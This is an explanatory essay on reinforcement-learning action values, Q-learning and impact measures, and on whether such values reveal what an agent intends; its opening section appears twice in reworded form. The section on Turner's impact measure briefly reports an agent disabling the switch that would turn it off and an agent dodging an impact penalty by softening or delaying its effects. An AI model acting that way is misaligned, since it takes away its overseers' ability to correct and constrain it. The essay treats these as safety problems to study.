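# Reading an agent's intentions from differences in its action values

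## Action values and how agents use them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. For each available action, many of these agents keep an estimate of the total reward that will follow if they take it. Researchers call this estimate an action value, or Q-value. Suppose a robot comes to a fork and turns left, and its action values are 9 for left and 5.4 for right. The question is whether we can infer from these values what the robot was trying to do.

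People who examine an agent's values usually want to know whether it acted in order to bring about a particular outcome, for example whether the robot turned left in order to deliver the parcel that lies that way or whether the delivery was incidental. This question is narrower than the one addressed by the "reward hypothesis" in Sutton and Barto's (2018) standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. On that view, the robot was after reward and 9 is more than 5.4, which fully explains its choice. Murphy (2024), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". I don't think the narrower question can even be stated clearly until those terms are defined.

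## Action values and how agents use them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Many of these agents keep an estimate, for each action open to them, of the total reward that will follow if they take it. This estimate is called an action value, or Q-value. Suppose a robot turns left at a fork, and its action values are 9 for left and 5.4 for right. Can we infer from these values what the robot was trying to do?

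An action value is a forecast of total reward, and it doesn't identify the outcome that earns the reward. People who look into an agent's values usually want to know about that outcome. They ask, for example, whether the robot turned left in order to deliver the parcel that lies that way, or whether the delivery was incidental to the turn. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), states a broader "reward hypothesis", that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. On that view, the robot was after reward, and it turned left because 9 is more than 5.4. Murphy (2024), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, remarks that the truth of the hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

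### States, rewards and values

The robot at the fork has three actions: go left, go right, or wait. Going left takes the robot in one step to a place where its next action delivers a parcel, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Going right takes it in one step to a charger, where its next action plugs it in, which gives a reward of 6 and also ends the run. Waiting leaves it at the fork. Moving and waiting give no immediate reward.

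The fork, the parcel's drop-off point and the charger are *states*. A state is a description of the situation complete enough that what happens next depends only on the state and the action. The designer uses the *reward* to tell the agent what to achieve. Sutton and Barto warn against using it to tell the agent how. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them but still lose the game. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can be fixed ("always go left at the fork") or random ("pick one of the three with equal chance").

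Most agents count later rewards for less than earlier ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor*, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. The robot has γ = 0.9, so a reward from its next action counts in full, and a reward of 10 from the action after that is worth 9 now. With γ = 0, neither the parcel nor the charger would affect the robot's action values at the fork, since no action there gives an immediate reward.

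The *state value*, V(s), is the expected total discounted reward from state s onward if the agent follows a given policy. The *action value*, Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. Action values are useful for comparing options because the first action need not be one the policy would choose.

The *Bellman equation* ties these values together across time:

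Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ V(s′)]

In words, the value of an action is the reward r it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the state s′ where the agent ends up. The state value, in turn, is the average of the action values in that state, weighted by how often the policy picks each action. If the policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy collects more expected reward from any state, the average collapses into a maximum, because an optimal policy only ever picks a best action. The equation then reads:

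Q(s, a) = expected value of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state.

For the robot the arithmetic is short. Delivering the parcel is worth 10 and plugging in is worth 6, since the run stops there. One step earlier, at the fork:

- Left: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- Right: 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.
- Wait: 0 + 0.9 × (the best value at the fork) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

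The value of waiting is 0.9 times the best value at the fork, where waiting is itself one of the three actions. If waiting were the best of them, its value would have to equal 0.9 times itself, which is possible only if it is zero. Left is worth 9, so the best value at the fork is 9.

The 8.1 for waiting comes entirely from the parcel. Waiting achieves nothing itself, but it scores well above going to the charger because an optimal robot that waits once will go left next time, and the delay loses only a tenth of the value. With a discount factor of 0.5, the values would be 5 for left, 3 for right and 2.5 for waiting, so waiting would rank last even though each action would still do the same thing. There is also no single obvious figure for how much the robot "gained" by going left. The gain is 3.6 compared with right and 0.9 compared with waiting, and other subtractions are possible.

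Action values also depend on the agent's policy. Suppose the robot chooses among its three actions at the fork with equal probability. Left is still worth 9 and right 5.4, because after either move there is only one thing left to do. The state value V of the fork is then V = (9 + 5.4 + 0.9V) / 3, which gives about 6.86, and waiting is worth 0.9 times that, about 6.17. Sutton and Barto give an example with a larger difference, a five-by-five grid in which the agent receives a reward of 10 whenever it leaves one special square. With a discount factor of 0.9, that square is worth 8.8 to an agent that moves at random and 24.4 to one that moves optimally. From here on, the robot's values are the optimal ones: left 9, right 5.4, wait 8.1.

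### How Q-learning estimates action values

Working backward from the rewards requires knowing what each action leads to, and agents seldom know this. Even when they do, the calculation can take too long. Sutton and Barto estimate that backgammon has about 10^20 states and that solving its Bellman equation would take the fastest computers thousands of years. Agents therefore estimate their action values from experience.

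*Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, is the best-known way of doing this. The agent starts with arbitrary values, often zero. After each action it looks at the reward r and the new state s′, and adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The expression r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the action's value, based on one observed reward and the agent's current estimate of the next state's value. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves the old estimate toward the new one.

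Take the robot with every value at zero and α = 0.5. On its first run it goes left. The reward is 0 and the next state's best value is also 0, so nothing changes. It then delivers the parcel, and the value of delivering rises from 0 to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5. On the second run it goes left again, and this time there is something to learn from:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25

The new value of left is 2.25. A third run raises it to 4.5, and with more runs it approaches 9. Information about the parcel travels back one step per run and reaches the fork only as a number. As Sutton and Barto point out, an agent with optimal action values can choose the best action without knowing anything about the states that follow. This is convenient for the engineer, but it also means that the robot can correctly go left every time without storing any prediction that a parcel lies ahead.

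Q-learning with a table that has one entry per state and action converges to the optimal action values with probability 1, provided that the agent keeps updating every entry and the step sizes shrink suitably. This guarantee doesn't extend to agents that replace the table with an approximation such as a neural network. Murphy notes that Q-learning may diverge in that case.

Because its update uses the maximum value over next actions, Q-learning estimates the values of optimal behavior even when the agent follows a different policy while learning. Sutton and Barto demonstrate this in a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and stepping off a cliff gives −100, with agents that move randomly a tenth of the time. The Q-learning agent learned correct values for the shortest path, which runs along the cliff edge, but its random moves occasionally took it over. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm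 that uses the value of the agent's actual next action instead of the best one, learned a longer path away from the edge and collected more reward during training.

### From values to choices

The simplest way for an agent to choose using its action values is *greedy choice*, which means always taking the action with the highest value. A greedy robot at the fork goes left every time. It would still go left if waiting were worth 8.99, because greedy choice depends only on the order of the values.

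A purely greedy agent learns poorly. Sutton and Barto ran one on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions of unknown average reward, and it found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its early tries of the best action had gone badly, and it never tried that action again. A common remedy is to choose greedily most of the time but pick at random from all the actions with a small probability ε (epsilon). With ε = 0.1, the robot goes left about 93% of the time, and waits or goes right about 3% of the time each. It goes right only when it picks at random, so those moves are not evidence of how it values the charger.

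*Softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann choice, takes the size of the gaps into account. The agent chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × action value). The number β (beta) sets how strongly differences in value steer the choice. At β = 0 the agent ignores its values altogether, and as β grows the rule approaches greedy choice. (Many authors write the same rule with a temperature, which is 1/β.) For the robot's three values the rule gives:

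| β | Left (9) | Wait (8.1) | Right (5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| 1 | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | under 0.1% |

The ratio between any two of these probabilities depends only on β and the difference between the two values. At β = 1 the robot goes left about 37 times as often as right, because exp(3.6) is about 37. Adding 100 to all three values would not change the probabilities.

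Murphy compares the two kinds of randomness for a choice between two actions. With estimated rewards of 4.9 and 5.1, an agent that explores a tenth of the time takes the better action with probability 0.95, and a softmax agent with a temperature of 1 takes it with probability 0.55. With estimates of 1 and 9, the exploring agent's probability is still 0.95 and the softmax agent's rounds to 1. So an observer who knows only that an agent picked the higher-valued action learns very different things depending on the agent's rule and, with softmax, on β.

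Greedy and softmax agents use their action values directly when they act. In an *actor-critic* agent, values affect actions less directly. The actor is a policy with its own adjustable parameters, and it chooses the actions. The critic is a separate part that estimates values. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the critic as sending the actor an error signal, which the actor uses to improve. Suppose the critic values the fork at 5 and the parcel's drop-off point at 8. The robot goes left and receives no reward, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The positive error means that the move turned out better than the critic estimated, so the actor becomes a little more likely to choose left at the fork.

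The actor may hold a score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the exponential formula used in softmax choice. Sutton and Barto call these scores preferences and distinguish them from the similar-looking action values. Unlike an action value, which has a correct figure to settle at (9 for left), a preference has no correct figure. If going left is always best, training can push the preference for left above the others without limit, so a gap of 50 between left and right would not show how much more reward left brings.

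Some actor-critic agents have no action values to inspect. In Murphy's summary of popular methods, A2C learns a policy and state values only, while DDPG and soft actor-critic learn a policy and action values. Even when agents like these have action values, they use them only during training. Sutton and Barto write that a value function "is not required for action selection", so a trained actor-critic robot would still turn left at the fork if its critic were deleted.

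## Four quantities that pass for a gain in action value

Researchers use at least four different subtractions to put a number on what an agent gained by an action, such as the robot's left turn at the fork, where left was worth 9, waiting 8.1 and right 5.4. The phrase "Q-value increment" can cover any of them. For the same left turn they give these figures:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
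|---|---|---|---|
| Value gap | 9 − 8.1, or 9 − 5.4 | 0.9 or 3.6 | How much worse was a particular alternative? |
| Advantage | 9 − 9 | 0 | How much better is this action than the agent's usual behavior here? |
| Change in value over time | 10 − 9 | 1 | How much more is the new state worth than the old one? |
| Difference from doing nothing | 9 − 8.1 | 0.9 | What does acting now add to standing by? |

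The 0.9 appears twice only because waiting is the robot's second-best action. If the robot could also take a slower route to the parcel, with an action value of 8.5, the gap to the next best action would shrink to 0.5, but the difference from doing nothing would stay at 0.9.

### The value gap

The value gap is Q(s, a) − Q(s, b), the action value of one action minus that of a named alternative in the same state. Researchers have mostly used it to find when an agent's choice matters.

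Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had one agent teach another by suggesting actions, with a cap on the number of suggestions. They tried this in Pac-Man and in Mountain Car, a standard driving task, and found that the same amount of advice could have different effects on the student depending on when it came. A teacher with few suggestions to spare would do well to spend them where a wrong move is costly. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, credit Torrey and Taylor with the notion of *state importance*, which they define as

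I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Importance is the difference in value between the best and worst actions. It is 3.6 at the fork and 0 at the parcel's drop-off point, where the robot has only one available action.

Amir and Amir used this measure to choose video clips for people who want to get to know an agent. Their algorithm, also called HIGHLIGHTS, runs the agent in simulation and computes the importance of each state it passes through. It keeps a short list of the most important states, and a new state replaces the least important one if it scores higher. Each state on the list becomes a clip that includes what happened just before and after. In their experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, drawn from 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man.

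They tested the summaries with agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf, earning a bonus for picking the better player. Their odds of choosing correctly were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS clearly beat random clips across all the comparisons. A variant that avoids near-duplicate clips did better still on the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game agents. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still uses HIGHLIGHTS as the baseline in its user study.

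These experiments measured whether people could tell a strong player from a weak one. Some participants also described what the agent was trying to do. One praised "how well the player baited the ghosts", a claim about purpose that the experiment could not check. Pac-Man may have lured the ghosts in order to eat them, or it may have been heading for a power pellet with the ghosts close behind.

Other researchers subtract the average or the second-best action value instead of the worst. Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, look for *critical states*, in which one action is worth much more than the others. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) gives their formula as the best action value minus the plain average of all the action values, which is 9 − 7.5 = 1.5 at the fork. *Integrating Policy Summaries with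 Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) subtracts the second-best value, which gives 0.9.

The choice matters more than these figures suggest. Suppose the robot could also drive into a wall, at a value of −20. The gap to the worst action jumps from 3.6 to 29 and the gap to the average from 1.5 to about 8.4, even though the robot still turns left and would never drive into the wall. The gap to the second-best action stays at 0.9. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their measure may make little sense when an agent has many actions and would never consider the worst one. They also point out that importance is calculated from the agent's own action values, so a poor agent may not give high importance to the states that people would consider important.

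Huang and colleagues have a second measure, which needs no action values. It treats a state as critical when the policy's entropy is low, meaning the agent puts nearly all its probability on one action. But under softmax choice, entropy depends on β as well as on the action values. The robot goes left 70% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5, so the fork looks more critical at β = 5 even though the action values are the same.

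All these value gaps measure the effect of a single deviation, after which the agent returns to its policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) wanted to show people what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In the states with the largest gaps, their agents had a strong incentive to return to the original path after one different action, so the alternative outcome was almost identical to the real one. They note that this depends on the domain, since some mistakes can't be undone. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, Lee (2022) has the agent switch to a different policy from a given state onward, and calls the state important if the switch makes a large difference to the reward collected afterward. At the fork, waiting once lowers the robot's expected return by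 0.9, while switching to a policy of always waiting lowers it by the full 9.

### The advantage

The advantage of an action is A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), its action value minus the state value under the same policy. It measures how much better or worse the action is than the agent's average behavior in that state.

For the optimal robot, the fork has a value of 9, and the advantages are 0 for left, −0.9 for waiting and −3.6 for right. Under an optimal policy V(s) = max Q(s, a), so in every state of every task the best action has an advantage of zero, and no action of a perfectly trained agent has a positive advantage.

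The same thing happens with bad policies, as long as they are fixed. Lee writes the state value of a fixed policy as V(s) = Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the action the policy picks in state s, so that action has an advantage of zero by definition. A robot that always goes right has a state value of 5.4 at the fork. Its advantage is 0 for going right and 3.6 for going left, which it never does.

With a random policy, some of the agent's actions can have positive advantages, but these have to cancel out. Since V(s) is itself the policy-weighted average of the action values, the average of the advantages with the same weights is

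Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) − V(s) = 0

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. For the robot that chooses each action a third of the time, the fork is worth 6.86. Left has an advantage of 2.14, waiting −0.69 and right −1.46, and up to rounding these add to zero.

This makes the advantage a poor measure of how committed an agent is to a goal. Suppose the robot learns to go left 98% of the time and splits the remaining 2% evenly between waiting and going right. The value of the fork is now about 8.95, and the advantage of left has dropped from 2.14 to about 0.05. The reward for the parcel is still 10 and the action value of left is still 9. The advantage fell because it compares turning left with the robot's usual behavior, which is now to turn left. This is what an engineer training an actor wants, because there is less left to correct. But an observer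 who used the advantage to measure purpose would conclude that the robot cared less about its destination as it went there more reliably.

### The change in value over time

An observer can also compare two moments instead of two actions. The change in value over time is V(s′) − V(s), the value of the next state minus the value of the present one. When the robot turns left, it moves from a state worth 9 to one worth 10, so the change is 1.

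It's tempting to read a rising value as progress toward a goal. If the values are correct and no reward arrives on the way, however, the Bellman equation for a predictable step along the best path is V(s) = γV(s′). The next state is worth V(s)/γ, which with γ = 0.9 is about 11% more. A robot that starts five steps from the drop-off point passes through states worth 5.9, 6.6, 7.3, 8.1, 9 and finally 10. Without discounting, all six would be worth 10, and the value would not rise at all on the way to the parcel. The robot that always goes right moves from a state worth 5.4 to one worth 6, which is also a rise of 11%. The rate of the rise gives away the discount factor and nothing about the destination. (Extra rewards along the way and the length of a time step complicate the picture, and come up later among the correct values that are easily misread.)

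The value also falls when the robot appears to succeed. When it delivers the parcel, it receives a reward of 10 and the run ends, so the value of its situation drops from 10 to 0.

The *temporal-difference error* corrects for both effects. It is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the quantity that the critic sent to the actor in the previous section. For the left turn it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and for the delivery it is 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. It is −0.9 for waiting and −3.6 for going right, matching the optimal robot's advantages. In general, the average temporal-difference error after an action equals the action's advantage, because the average of r + γV(s′) is the action value.

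So an agent with correct values that follows its own policy has errors that average out to zero, and its pursuit of a goal does not explain an unexpected rise. One possible explanation is luck. Suppose the drop-off point pays 14 on half of all days and 10 on the others, and the robot finds out only on arrival. The left turn is then worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, and the error is +1.8 on days that pay 14 and −1.8 on days that pay 10, although the robot makes the same turn for the same reason. If the policy is random, the luck can also come from the agent's own choice of action. The robot that picks its actions with equal chance has an error of 2.14 whenever it goes left. The remaining possibility is that the values were wrong. The actor-critic robot of the previous section had an error of 2.2 on its left turn because its critic had valued the fork at only 5.

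Neuroscientists know this quantity from studies of the brain. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a PFC-Inspired Reservoir Model* (Nakamura and Katori, 2026) recounts the 1997 finding by Schultz and colleagues that dopamine neurons in monkeys respond to deviations from predicted reward, not to reward itself. On that account, a burst of dopamine signals that things are going better than predicted, so a monkey that gets exactly the juice it was working for would show no burst.

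### Ranking whole runs

Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, give a rare side-by-side test of several of these quantities. They wanted to find which of the runs an agent produces during training best show how it solves its task. They take the gap in value between the best and worst actions in each state and multiply it by a second term, for which they tried several candidates. One, which resembles an advantage, is the chosen action's value minus the mean value of all actions, divided by the standard deviation of those values. Another is the size of the temporal-difference error. They settled on a "goal" term, |V(s)/V(s_final)|, which is the value of the current state relative to that of the goal state. A run's score is the average of this product over its steps.

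They tested the scores on two simulated control tasks. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a spacecraft within 1,000 steps. The five highest-ranked runs under each score had these averages:

| Score | Reward | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap alone | 116.87 | 1,000 |
| Value gap × temporal-difference error | 117.37 | 1,000 |
| Value gap × advantage-like term | 188.12 | 433.2 |
| Value gap × goal term | 207.13 | 319.2 |

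In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm as fast as possible, the top runs took 70.0 steps on average with the value gap alone, only slightly more than the 68.8 with the goal term. Clifford F and colleagues then took the best run under each score, forced a different action at each point along it, and let the agent carry on from there. In Acrobot, every detour from the goal-term run took longer than the original. Some detours from the value-gap run were shorter than the original, so that run was not optimal.

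The goal term evidently helped in LunarLander. Despite its name, it measures how much total reward lies ahead, whatever that reward is for, and it doesn't depend on which action the agent takes. At the fork it is 9/10, so the product is 3.6 × 0.9 = 3.24 whether the robot then turns left, turns right or waits.

Averaging over steps also makes a run look more important when the robot waits where a mistake would be serious. A run straight to the parcel scores (3.24 + 0)/2 = 1.62, since the robot has no choice to make at the drop-off point. If the robot waits once before turning left, it spends two steps at the fork, and the score rises to (3.24 + 3.24 + 0)/3 = 2.16. The value gap alone has the same flaw, which may be why it favored LunarLander runs that used all 1,000 steps.

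### The difference from doing nothing

The difference from doing nothing is Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅), where ∅ is an action the designer has marked as inactive. If that action is waiting, the difference is 0.9 for the left turn and −2.7 for the right turn.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) builds a safety method on this subtraction. The worry is that a reward function leaves out much of what people care about, so an agent that pursues it single-mindedly may do a lot of damage. The method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent auxiliary goals in addition to its real one. For each action, it compares how well the agent could achieve each auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing. It penalizes any change, up or down, because a loss means the agent has used up options and a gain means it has acquired power that it could use for other ends.

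An auxiliary goal might reward only charging, with 6 for plugging in and nothing for the parcel. Under this goal, going right is worth 5.4, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86 because the robot can still go right on the next step. Going left is worth 0 because the run ends at the drop-off point. Compared with waiting, going left therefore changes the charger-only value by −4.86, and going right by +0.54.

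In a simplified version of the method, with one point of penalty canceling one point of reward, left is now worth 9 − 4.86 = 4.14 and right 5.4 − 0.54 = 4.86. The robot goes to the charger. (Turner's version scales the penalty by the impact of a small reference act, such as making one paperclip.)

The loss of 4.86 follows from the layout of the paths, so it would be the same whether the robot went left to deliver the parcel, to avoid the charger, or by accident. That suits Turner's purpose, since the method is meant to limit side effects whether or not an agent intends them.

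The result also depends on what doing nothing would lead to. In one of Turner's examples, the agent expects that if it does nothing, a person will switch it off and it will be unable to attain any goals. Disabling the switch would let it attain several goals, so that action incurs a large penalty.

Turner tested the method in seven small grid worlds, with hazards such as a vase in the agent's path and a dog crossing it, and concluded that the results supported the method's basic premises. A version that used Q-learning instead of planning had trouble in two of these worlds because it could only compare an action with waiting for a single step.

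An agent under an impact penalty has a reason to get around it, and Turner lists several ways it might do so. For example, it could soften the effects of a planned action in advance, or delay them until the penalty no longer counts them. Turner's remedy, *intent verification*, applies the same subtraction to the agent's own goal. Turner argues that an agent working toward a goal should only take actions that make the goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Any action that fails to raise the goal's attainable value in this way incurs an extra penalty, because it may be a way to dodge the impact penalty. At the fork, with the robot's ordinary reward as its goal, turning left passes this test by 0.9 and turning right fails it.

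This comes close to reading an intention from a difference in action values, but readers of the proposal soon raised objections, including one about timing. If an agent can carry out its plan equally well later, starting now gains nothing over waiting, so the test would block the plan until the last possible moment. Turner granted this for fully predictable environments but didn't expect such cases to be common. The robot's left turn passes the test only because of discounting. Without discounting, turning left and waiting are both worth 10, so the turn fails even though the robot is still heading for the parcel.

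Another objection was that honest restraint can look like evasion. Suppose an agent orders one paperclip from a machine and then has to confirm that it wants no more. Confirming reduces the number of paperclips the agent can still get, which makes the action suspicious under the test, yet the impact penalty should encourage this kind of modest behavior. Turner replied that a modest plan can still beat doing nothing at each step, but conceded that how far this holds is an open question.

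Passing the test also proves little. Turner shows that whenever an agent changes how attainable its own goal is, it also changes how attainable some other goal is, because other goals reward the same outcomes. Turning left helps the robot deliver the parcel, but it would help just as much if the robot had some other reason to be near the drop-off point.

### A decision that matters and a decision made for a purpose

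A large value gap means a lot is at stake in the decision, but this may be due entirely to the option the agent rejected. Suppose a fault makes the charger dangerous, so that plugging in gives a reward of −50 instead of 6. Going right is now worth −45, and the gap between the best and worst actions at the fork grows from 3.6 to 54. The decision matters fifteen times as much, but turning left still leads to the same parcel for the same reward. If a second path led to the drop-off point just as quickly, the gap between the best two actions would be 0, yet the robot could be delivering the parcel just as deliberately.

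*Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method for finding states that an agent should aim for. States with large value gaps are often poor candidates. In the paper's Pac-Man examples, the large gaps occur directly next to the food, where one wrong move means missing it. Pac-Man has the most to lose in these states, but they are not necessarily worth aiming for.

Nakamura and Katori could connect action values to a goal more easily because they had set the goal themselves. Their simulated agent is shown one of eight targets on a grid, has to remember it through a delay, and then moves toward it in several steps. Among other measures, they used a difference in action values to test whether the remembered target still affected the choice of moves. Testing memory alone was not enough, because they could read the target from the network's internal state during the delay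 even in versions of the model without short-term changes in its connections, but with noise added these versions reached the target only 49.5% of the time.

An observer of the robot at the fork has only the action values and no independent record of the goal. The designer could split the reward of 10 at the end of the left path into 5 for delivering the parcel and 5 for clearing the corridor. The left turn would still be worth 9, and the results of all four subtractions would stay the same.

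## What it is for an agent to intend an outcome

An agent intends an outcome when it acts for the sake of that outcome. For example, a robot *intends* to deliver a parcel if it turns left at a fork in order to deliver it. A preference only ranks options, so the robot can prefer charging to standing still without intending to charge. Charging can even be one of its goals, an outcome it will seek when it gets the chance, while it drives away from the charger. The robot may also expect the rough floor of the left corridor to wear down its tires, but it doesn't turn left for that reason.

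People often have one of these attitudes without the others. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) points out that people sometimes intend to exercise without wanting to, and that someone who gets a snack from the fridge needn't intend to disappoint the next person who looks for it. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, finds it clear that a fully rational person can foresee an important side effect without intending it, but puzzling how this is possible.

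No definition of intention is generally accepted. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that proposes an "intention quotient" based on an agent's chance of reaching an outcome, notes that a standard book on multiagent systems called trying to define intention formally "the road to hell". Intention is hard to define partly because the word covers both plans for the future and the purpose of a present act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Donald Davidson at first explained intention through action alone. He later saw that this left out cases such as a person who intends to write a book review but hasn't yet opened the book.

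### Commitment to a plan

*Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (Bratman, 1987) treats intentions as parts of plans, which are usually incomplete. Someone who intends to fly to Boston on Friday still has to work out how to get to the airport, will turn down a Friday meeting at home, and will look for another flight if the airline cancels. *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) formalizes these features of intention in a logic for artificial agents, in which a committed agent keeps a goal until it achieves the goal, finds it impossible, or loses its reason for pursuing it. Bratman later argues, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, that it is rational to resist reconsidering one's intentions, often out of habit. This suits agents who have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others.

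Action values provide no such commitment. Suppose the left corridor were ten steps long, and the charger's reward rose when the robot was halfway along it, making turning back worth slightly more than going on. A greedy robot with up-to-date values would turn back at once, because it makes a new choice at every step. If intention requires commitment in Bratman's sense, this robot never intends anything, even if it reliably delivers parcels.

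Some doubt that an agent needs such a commitment. Rao and Georgeff (1995) report that decision theorists question why an agent should have intentions in addition to beliefs and desires. *Minimalism about Intentions* defends a simpler account based on the end for which a person acts, as when someone cleans a car's oil pump in order to fix the car. This account is closer to our question about the robot, since we want to know the end for which it turns left.

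One useful idea from the planning tradition is that an agent should drop an intention if the outcome will come about anyway. A well-known puzzle shows how easily an agent can misapply this idea. A villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley plans to rescue her. He trusts his plan, concludes that she will be safe, and drops the plan as unnecessary. He should have asked whether Nell would be safe if he did something else.

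### Desire, belief and acting on the belief

Criminal courts have to decide whether a person intended the result of an act. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) quotes a 1990 definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Under this definition, which doesn't mention planning, a person acts with the intention of bringing about X if they want X, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief.

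The last condition matters in a case that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. The thought makes Louis so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he didn't run over the pedestrian out of a belief that it would kill his uncle, so he didn't intend this death.

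Duff also gives a shorter test, which is that people intend the effects whose absence would make their action a failure in their own eyes. By this test, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, because they wouldn't consider the plan a failure if everyone survived. The law may still hold the bomber responsible for intending the deaths. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) distinguishes *direct intent*, which requires that the agent desire the outcome, from *indirect intent*, which also covers almost certain side effects. Direct intent is the relevant kind for finding out what an agent was trying to do.

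We could treat the robot's reward for the parcel as a desire and its action values as a belief. We would still need a way to check that it turned left because of the parcel.

### Would the agent still do it?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, ask what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome. They can calculate the answer because they assume that the agent maximizes expected *utility*, a number for how much it values each way things could turn out. They also define intending an act, as opposed to an outcome. An agent intends an act if it has an alternative and no alternative has higher expected utility. The robot's usual left turn meets this definition, but a right turn that it makes while exploring at random doesn't.

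Ward and colleagues build on this approach. In the simplest version of their definition, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were going to get it anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, since knowing it would burn anyway wouldn't have stopped him from starting the fire.

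The robot can have a side effect that it is rewarded for. Suppose a sensor at the drop-off point detects the robot and pays a bonus of 1 at the same step as the delivery. Left is now worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 and right is still worth 5.4. The bonus supplies 0.9 of the 4.5 gap between them, or a fifth. To test what the robot intended, we guarantee an outcome even if it goes right:

| Guaranteed if the robot goes right | Value of left | Value of right | Robot goes |
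|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.9 | 5.4 | Left |
| The bonus | 9.9 | 0.9 × (6 + 1) = 6.3 | Left |
| The parcel | 9.9 | 0.9 × (6 + 10) = 14.4 | Right |
| Both | 9.9 | 0.9 × (6 + 10 + 1) = 15.3 | Right |

The robot still goes left if the bonus is certain, but it goes right if the delivery is certain. So it intended the delivery and merely expected the bonus. The bonus was not a fifth of its intention, because an outcome's share of the gap in value between left and right doesn't determine whether the robot intended it. If the bonus were 5, it would supply 4.5 of an 8.1 gap, which is more than half, but it would still be a side effect because guaranteeing it would only raise the value of right to 9.9, against 13.5 for left.

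The criterion is whether an outcome contributes enough to close the whole gap by itself. The parcel contributes 9 to the value of left, which is more than the gap of 4.5, and the bonus contributes only 0.9.

Logicians treat the side-effect problem as a question about *closure principles*, rules under which intending one thing commits an agent to intending certain things that follow from it. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) presents a logic in which several of these rules fail.

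### Several reasons at once

An agent may also have several reasons for an action, any one of which would be enough. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is meeting Sibella for lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Neither death passes the test when taken alone, although Louis clearly intends both.

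The second version of Ward and colleagues' definition solves this by guaranteeing outcomes in sets. An agent intends an outcome if it belongs to a set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, makes another action just as good, and no smaller set within it does the same. The set must be minimal so that side effects don't count as intended. In the table above, guaranteeing the parcel and the bonus together also sends the robot right, but the bonus isn't intended, because guaranteeing the parcel alone is enough.

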